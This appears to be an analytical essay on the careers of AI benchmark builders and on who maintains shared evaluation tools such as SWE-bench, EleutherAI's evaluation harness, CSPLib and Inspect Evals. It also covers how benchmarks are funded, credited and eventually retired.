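Jimenez listed SWE-bench first in the research section of an older CV and noted its oral presentation at ICLR. He now says on his homepage that he has completed his doctorate and works as an AI researcher, but he doesn't name an employer.

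Press spent the first six years of his career mainly designing language models, and now introduces himself as a developer of new benchmarks. His page lists ten. For several, he names the companies that use them, and for SWE-bench he adds a White House report, press coverage and more than 20 million downloads, though an older passage on the page gives 2 million. He evidently expects readers to value this kind of use, much of which wouldn't appear in a citation count.

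Benchmarks can also attract research money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,045,620 for Princeton to develop a benchmark for AI agents in software engineering. Karthik Narasimhan, the last author of the SWE-bench paper, leads the project. The grant page doesn't mention SWE-bench, so it isn't clear whether that benchmark's success led to the grant.

The team has meanwhile built several successors. The newest, ProgramBench, tests whether models can recreate whole programs, such as the database SQLite, without internet access. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), every leading model scored 0% when ProgramBench launched in May 2026. A builder already known for one standard test can more easily get people to try the next. A new benchmark also brings a new paper, which repairing SWE-bench Verified might not.

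### Turning an evaluation into a company

A benchmark can also lead to a career by becoming a company, as LMArena did in 2025. It began as a university project called Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes.

SWE-bench is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can download, so its builders have little to sell. LMArena collects new judgements from users every day, which developers may be willing to pay for. Such data is hard for academics to get. In the Latent Space interview, Yang said that coding companies such as Cursor have rich records of how people use their products, while academics have to simulate users or build something as appealing as LMArena.

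A company can give its founders shares and its staff salaries, whether or not a promotion committee recognises the work. But the developers it ranks are also its most obvious customers, which creates a conflict of interest. Few benchmark builders could start such a company, because most test sets don't attract a large audience.

### Companies' share of benchmark authors

Many benchmark builders already work for companies, according to Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*). They recorded all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcing 139 models released in 2025, and classified the benchmarks' builders by the affiliations on their papers. SWE-bench Verified was the seventh most popular, on a measure that combines the number of developers and the number of models.

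| Authors' affiliation | All 231 benchmarks | Benchmarks dated 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Non-profit organisations | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Other, independent or government | 6.8% | 11.0% |

The first column understates the difference because it includes the 2025 benchmarks, which make up 28.1% of the sample. If they also account for 28.1% of the authors, then about 42% of authors on pre-2025 benchmarks were in industry and 41% in academia.

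The change comes mostly from benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, where academia's share falls from 38.2% for all benchmarks to 27.9% for those from 2025. Among benchmarks that Chinese developers highlighted, academia's share rises slightly, from 42.8% to 45.4%.

Baack and colleagues interpret this as a growing role for industry, but they warn that one year of announcements can't show trends over time. The sample includes older benchmarks only if developers still highlighted them in 2025, and new ones may disappear within a year. The study also counts SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, although OpenAI released it in August 2024. Counting authors gives more weight to benchmarks with long author lists.

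Companies' use of their own tests could explain much of the shift. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used to promote its own model. Of these, 52.8% dated from 2025, which is about 19 of the roughly 65 benchmarks from that year. Academics may therefore be building as many benchmarks as before but getting a smaller share of the attention.

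This would still be bad for academic careers if researchers increasingly choose tests based on announcements. A doctoral student can't make a company highlight a benchmark, and is less able than a company to pay dozens of developers to check one. But companies that build more benchmarks need people who know how, which may create jobs for academics with that experience. The affiliation figures can't show these moves, because they record where authors worked when they wrote the paper. Yao counts as an academic for SWE-bench even though he later joined OpenAI.

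Announcements also give little sign that developers respond to outside checks. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the test came after this report. That period was about half the year, so the criticism doesn't seem to have reduced the test's use.

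### What a study of careers would need

The careers of SWE-bench's builders are easy to trace because the benchmark succeeded. Journalists rarely interview people whose test appeared in a single paper, and some of those people may have left research. Even if building benchmarks harmed most careers, the builders of the most famous benchmarks could still have excellent jobs.

A cohort study would avoid this problem by choosing people before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. Researchers could record the jobs that every first author in the 2022 NeurIPS benchmark track held five years later, including jobs outside research. The comparison group would be first authors in that year's main programme with similar institutions, seniority and earlier citations. Without that matching, researchers might mistake the advantages of a Princeton doctorate for the effects of building a benchmark.

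The study would also need a lot of people. If 20% of the comparison group and 25% of the benchmark authors got university posts, it would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The track accepted about 460 papers in 2024, so researchers would have to combine several years of papers.

Comparing authors whose papers NeurIPS narrowly accepted with authors whose papers it narrowly rejected would give better evidence about causes, because the two groups should be very similar. But it would measure the value of getting a benchmark published, not of choosing to build one instead of a new method.

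Neither design would cover people like OpenAI's 93 developers, who don't appear in any author list. Researchers would have to find them through the companies that hired them and ask whether the work led to better jobs or only a few weeks' pay.

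## Who maintains shared evaluation tools, and what they get for it

People who maintain open-source evaluation tools are easier to trace than the developers who checked SWE-bench, because public records show who made each change to the tools. The best-documented case is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs many benchmarks on many models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute that began in 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, hosts the project.

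In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe what they learned from three years of developing the harness. They choose a default way of running each benchmark, which takes more judgement than it might seem, though they don't try to decide which benchmarks matter.

### Choosing how to run a benchmark

The harness can score a multiple-choice question by comparing how probable the model finds each answer. If *x* is the question and an answer *a* consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) *a₁* to *aₘ*, the harness calculates:

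log *P*(*a* | *x*) = Σⱼ log *p*(*aⱼ* | *x*, *a₁*, …, *aⱼ₋₁*)

The harness counts the answer with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" The model gives the single token "Paris" a probability of 0.2, for a total of −1.61. It gives each of the four tokens in "the city of Lyon" a probability of 0.5, for a total of −2.77, so it picks Paris. But every extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so the harness also offers a score that divides each total by the answer's length in bytes (here, the number of characters). This score is −0.32 for Paris and −0.17 for the city of Lyon, so the same model now picks Lyon and gets the question wrong.

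The wording of the question matters too. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common formats each:

| Model | ARC, no options shown | ARC, choosing a letter | MMLU, scoring full answers | MMLU, choosing a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |

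Guessing scores about 25%. Two of the models seem to do no better than that when they have to answer with a letter, while Mistral-7B does much better that way. A company that picks the better format for its own model and copies a rival's score from a paper can easily create a lead of ten points.

The maintainers usually adopt whatever procedure the developers of large models agree on. If there is no agreement, they follow the benchmark's official code, then common practice among evaluators, and finally their own preference among the existing versions. They put developers first partly because developers are hard to persuade and often don't let others test their models, so everyone else has to copy their methods to get comparable scores. As a result, the people who built a benchmark don't always decide how others run it.

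### Adding a benchmark and keeping it working

To add a benchmark to LM Evaluation Harness, a contributor copies the harness's code and writes a short configuration file, as the project's *Your First Task* explains. The file specifies the dataset, prompt wording, correct answers and metric. The project's rules also require contributors to test a publicly available model and compare its score with published results.

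Small oddities can make adding a benchmark slow. One ARC question has five options instead of four. MMLU's official score is an average over all questions, and averaging over the 57 subjects instead changes it by several percentage points. Biderman and colleagues write that no benchmark is truly trivial to add, and that they often have to ask a benchmark's creators what they intended.

Corrections also make old and new scores incomparable. Before version 0.4.0, the harness scored full answers on MMLU. Scoring the choice of letter instead changes Mistral-7B's result by about ten points, so a reader who doesn't know the version could mistake a change of software for progress. The configuration files therefore include a version number for each benchmark, and researchers commonly report which version of the harness they used.

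Maintaining shared evaluation tools doesn't produce a new test set or a record score. Much of its value comes from preventing errors in other researchers' work, which nobody can count.

### Who does the work and who pays

In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, recorded 9,961 GitHub stars for the harness and 628 open problem reports and proposed changes. The project was active, with at least 30 changes in the 90 days before mid-August. An apparently older count in the same data includes 872 changes by 59 people, one of whom made 247 (28%). The work was spread fairly widely, but losing that person would still have set the project back.

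EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. They also build training data, study how models learn and develop safeguards, so far fewer people must work mainly on the harness.

Volunteers did most of EleutherAI's early work. It became a formal non-profit in early 2023, with the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face among its funders, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* also reports grants from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. Neither article gives an amount for the harness alone. Hugging Face, which used the harness to run a popular leaderboard, was both one of its heaviest users and a funder of the organisation that maintained it.

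The maintainers also earned a publication. *Lessons from the Trenches* has 30 authors, ten of whom list EleutherAI as an affiliation. The others come from universities and companies, including Brown, Yale and Amazon. Software projects rarely credit authors this generously, but the maintainers got this credit by writing a separate paper with new experiments and advice. More fixes to the code would not have earned them a second publication.

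### Citations to the harness and to its benchmarks

According to its download page, EleutherAI's *lm-eval* software has been used in hundreds of papers and is used internally by dozens of organisations, including Nvidia and Cohere. Much of that internal use probably never leads to a citation.

The citations that do exist are scattered. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the same description links the words "hundreds of papers" to a search that combines ten Google Scholar records. Researchers have probably cited the software with different titles and years, which Google Scholar treats as different works. A famous benchmark is less likely to have this problem because it has one standard paper to cite.

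No published count seems to compare citations of the harness with citations of the benchmarks it runs, but a made-up example shows how a gap could arise. Suppose 600 papers use the harness and each reports scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU. If all of them cite the benchmarks but only half cite the harness, MMLU gains 600 citations and the harness gains 300. If those 300 are spread evenly over ten records, a hiring committee that looked up one record would see 30 citations and take the harness for a minor project.

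The harness can keep attracting citations long after any single benchmark falls out of use. When MMLU saturates, for example, researchers can use the harness to run its replacement. How much this helps an individual maintainer depends on whom the citation names. Biderman and colleagues cite the software itself as "Gao et al., 2023", although Leo Gao is not one of their paper's three lead authors.

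### Two services that ended in 2025

Papers With Code, the main source for research on how fields use datasets, shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Meta, which had acquired and funded the site, seems to have given no public explanation, and users had to work out for themselves whether the closure was permanent.

The old data are still available, so researchers can repeat studies of the past, but they no longer have the leaderboards or a steady supply of new results. Hugging Face's replacement, Trending Papers, is a feed of popular papers with links to their code. It helps researchers find new work but doesn't show which method has the best score on a task. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that the old web address now leads to this feed. Codesota offers its own leaderboards as a successor, so it has an interest in emphasising what is missing.

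Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, has also been rebuilding the leaderboards. He uses AI agents to extract results from papers and wrote in an online discussion that he was, for now, the one verifying them. The copy of Papers With Code that Koch and colleagues downloaded in 2021 linked 60,647 papers to datasets. Checking each for two minutes would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and researchers publish many more papers now. Agents greatly reduce the work of collecting results, but someone still has to take responsibility for errors.

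Papers With Code collected scores that researchers had reported, whereas Hugging Face ran the tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard itself, using the harness, so every model faced the same procedure. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, saying that its tests were becoming obsolete and could push developers towards the wrong improvements. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers had already trained their models to match the leaderboard's question format, down to the characters that separated parts of the prompt.

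The end of the leaderboard did less lasting damage. Researchers lost a free, independent comparison of open models, but those with the hardware can still run the harness on any model they can download. To fill in Papers With Code's missing years, people would have to find each result in a paper and check it by hand.

Neither closure seems to have cost benchmark authors any citations directly. The burden fell on users and on whoever volunteered to build a substitute.

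### Twenty years of CSPLib

These projects are all young, but CSPLib, a library of constraint problems, dates from 1999. In a constraint problem, a program has to find values that satisfy a set of rules. For example, it might have to produce a school timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. Ian Gent and Toby Walsh launched the library because researchers were testing their methods on a few puzzles and random problems that didn't resemble real ones.

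Gent and Walsh submitted a paper about CSPLib, their library of test problems, to the field's main conference, which accepted only a two-page version and a poster. They report in *CSPLib* (2019) that this work later passed 300 citations on Google Scholar, making it one of the three most cited papers either of them had written. They credit their correct guess that the field needed better test problems, rather than any great scientific insight.

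Other people have since done much of the work. Gent and Walsh handed the library to two new editors, who later passed it on to two more. Gent and Walsh recommend such handovers because new editors bring enthusiasm and know younger researchers who might contribute. But citations to the 1999 paper go to Gent and Walsh, however long others have kept the website running. They thank the later editors by name in their 2019 paper, but acknowledgements don't count as citations.

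The library's main weakness was a shortage of contributions. Many researchers used its problems but few submitted any, and in 2019 the most recent submission was about a year old. Gent and Walsh ask what credit people get for contributing. The current editors had responded by adding a ready-made citation to each problem's page, which credits the person who proposed it. They also held conference sessions where people wrote new entries together.

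Gent and Walsh give no evidence that the citations brought in more problems. To demonstrate the system, they cite the library's highest-numbered entry, a problem about choosing which items to pack. Its proposer, Özgür Akgün, was one of the editors.

CSPLib may have lasted partly because it needs little technical upkeep. Its founders, Gent and Walsh, chose to describe problems in ordinary language after a colleague, Barbara Smith, argued that any formal notation could stop people from finding the best way to represent a problem. A description in English doesn't stop working when a software library changes. But users have to turn each description into a program themselves, which the founders admit makes CSPLib harder to use than its rivals.

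### How common neglect is

*BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, is the most systematic assessment of benchmark upkeep. The team interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. At least two team members then assessed each of 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4). A benchmark received 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise.

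| Stage | All 24 benchmarks | For foundation models | For other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Maintenance | 9.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Documentation | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Design | 10.8 | 10.6 | 11.2 |

Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good, and maintenance scores just below that. But the score mostly measures whether users can get help. The three criteria are that the developers regularly check that the code is usable, keep a feedback channel open and name a contact person. A benchmark with a contact person and a feedback channel but unchecked code could score 15, 15 and 0, an average of 10.

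The implementation scores are more worrying. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and another four had one that reproduced only some of the results. Similarly, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that only 12 of 31 safety benchmarks ran without modification. The 24 that Reuel and colleagues chose were mainly well known, and obscure benchmarks are probably in worse condition.

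Solanke counts 137 stale code repositories among 195 safety benchmarks but never defines "stale", so the count may not be evidence of neglect. Of these benchmarks, 57 came out in 2023 and about 47 in 2024. If a repository is stale after a year without changes, the label would apply to nearly every benchmark from those years whose authors finished the work at publication. The same is true of the 96 Hugging Face datasets that Solanke counts as stale.

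A better measure would be the share of user reports that nobody answers, or the share of benchmarks that still run on current software. Without either, we can tell from 137 that most safety benchmark authors move on to other work, but not how much harm this does.

*Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, followed up on three Chinese safety benchmarks and found little activity after their launch. The organisation behind one of them, SuperCLUE-Safety, had posted updates about its other benchmarks at least weekly since September 2023 but none about the safety benchmark. It evidently had the staff to maintain benchmarks and chose to spend their time on others. Low demand is one possible reason, though three cases are too few to show whether safety benchmarks are neglected more than capability benchmarks.

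### Jobs in universities

Universities can employ maintainers as research software engineers, who write and maintain software for researchers. The available figures on these jobs are old. They come from a talk by Neil Chue Hong, director of the UK's Software Sustainability Institute, described in *Report on the Second Workshop on Sustainable Software for Science* (Katz, Choi and colleagues, 2015). In a survey of researchers at 15 British universities, 92% used research software and 56% had developed their own. But only 4% of the university jobs advertised over about four years involved software development, and only 17% of those had "software developer" or "software engineer" in the title.

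Multiplying the two percentages gives about seven jobs in every thousand. Most of the other software jobs had titles such as research associate, and the people in them were presumably expected to publish as usual. Someone could therefore spend most of the week maintaining software and still be assessed mainly on papers.

These figures come from an organisation that campaigns for better software careers, and they cover all sciences in one country. The profession has had more than a decade to grow since. The figures are good evidence that universities offered few such jobs in the early 2010s, but they don't show how a maintainer of AI benchmarks would fare in 2026.

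### Jobs at evaluators and public institutes

Specialist organisations may offer better prospects, because evaluation is a large part of their work. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, for example, lists its larger donations, including $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving for general support in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. A March 2025 grant specifically for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was only $70,000.

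General support is valuable for maintenance because an organisation can spend it on repairs that no donor would think of funding. But outsiders can't see how much goes to maintenance, since Epoch AI can use the same money for research on chips or economics. The maintainers' jobs also depend heavily on a few donors continuing to give.

The British government's AI Security Institute supports Inspect Evals, a shared collection of evaluations that run on the institute's Inspect software. According to the project's *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers no longer accept code for new evaluations, but people who have already built one can add it to a register instead. The maintainers give no reason for the change, which presumably leaves more of the upkeep with each evaluation's authors.

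The maintainers still accept corrections to existing evaluations. A language model checks each correction first, and the maintainers aim to review it within a couple of days. Contributors have to test their changes and raise an evaluation's version number if its results could be affected. They may use AI to write code, but a person has to review it, and contributors have to write their own replies to the maintainers' comments. This seems a sensible rule, because AI-written contributions take little effort to produce and can easily create more work for reviewers than they save.

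The maintainers give priority to established evaluations from major AI companies, respected academic groups or well-known safety organisations, which is a reasonable way to use limited time. As a result, a prominent benchmark is more likely to get free upkeep, while an unknown author has to maintain the code alone. This upkeep makes the benchmark easier to use and probably brings its authors more citations.

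Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away some of her staff for three or four times their pay. Employers clearly place a high value on experience at an organisation like EleutherAI, but she was talking about staff in general, and the companies may have hired them for their work on training models rather than on evaluation tools. High pay elsewhere also makes it harder for a non-profit to keep the people who understand its software.

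Very little evidence exists on what matters most for a maintainer's long-term career. No published study seems to compare maintainers' contract lengths, promotion rates or how often they become authors on papers that depend on their work. Evaluators and public institutes could supply much of this data from their staff records.

### Giving corrections and versions their own citations

Several proposals aim to make maintenance count as academic output. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends that every dataset have a permanent identifier, a standard citation, a version number and a named contact. The data-sharing sites Kaggle and Hugging Face already issue permanent identifiers, and OpenML counts downloads and experiments. Longjohn and colleagues draw on their experience as curators of such a site, so they know the practical problems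 but also have a reason to favour solutions that rely on curators.

A well-known correction shows the limits of this approach. A dataset about German bank customers, used since 1994 to test predictions of credit risk, had wrong or mixed-up descriptions for eight of its variables. For example, the description labeled customers who rented their homes as living rent-free. Ulrike Groemping traced the data to its sources and released a corrected version under a new name in 2019. Researchers could cite her version, but many have used the original.

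As with MMLU, the reason is probably that people who switch to a corrected version can't compare their scores with earlier ones. A citable correction gives its author credit only if people use it, so it works best when reviewers or data hosts also push users towards the new version.

Credit for individual contributors has had mixed results. CSPLib's citations had no demonstrated effect. Authorship is a stronger reward, and both the harness's maintainers and the experts who checked MMLU received it. But authorship requires a paper, and a project can't publish one every time a volunteer fixes something. The 2014 software workshop also proposed machine-readable credit files and prizes for software. There is no good evidence that either has changed hiring decisions for people who maintain benchmarks.

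### Counting data review as service

Universities expect academics to review papers, and could expect them to check datasets too. This already happens to some extent, since the NeurIPS benchmark track relies on thousands of volunteer reviewers. But these reviewers look at a dataset once, before publication, when few people have used it and many errors are still unknown.

Longjohn and colleagues want data-sharing sites to review datasets before release and to collect users' reports afterwards. They suggest bringing in outside specialists, such as the Data Curation Network, because a general site can't employ an expert in every field. Some large sites, including Zenodo and Mendeley, are meant for storage and don't review data.

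Counting this work as service would cost universities almost nothing, but it would be a weak reward because committees usually give service less weight than research. There seems to be no published case of a university promoting someone mainly for checking datasets. Service credit would help most with short tasks that an academic can do alongside research, and it wouldn't support someone who maintains a tool full-time.

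### Paying for upkeep and planning its end

Direct funding has the best record of keeping tools running, as the harness and Inspect Evals show. Papers With Code shows the risk of relying on one company, which can stop paying at any time. A funder could reduce the damage from a closure by requiring regular public copies of the data and a few months' notice. CSPLib's practice of finding new editors before the old ones lose interest is even cheaper, but it works best for a project that needs little technical work.

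Authors could also plan when to stop maintaining a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues ask developers who no longer maintain a benchmark to mark it clearly as retired, but did not score this because they assessed only active benchmarks. Longjohn and colleagues found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. Creators often remove one without explaining why or telling people to stop using it.

Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, is a better example. Its creators withdrew it because of offensive content and asked researchers to stop using it. Papers With Code kept a page for the dataset with a prominent warning, so anyone who looked it up would see the request. When Meta closed the site, the warning went offline along with the leaderboards.
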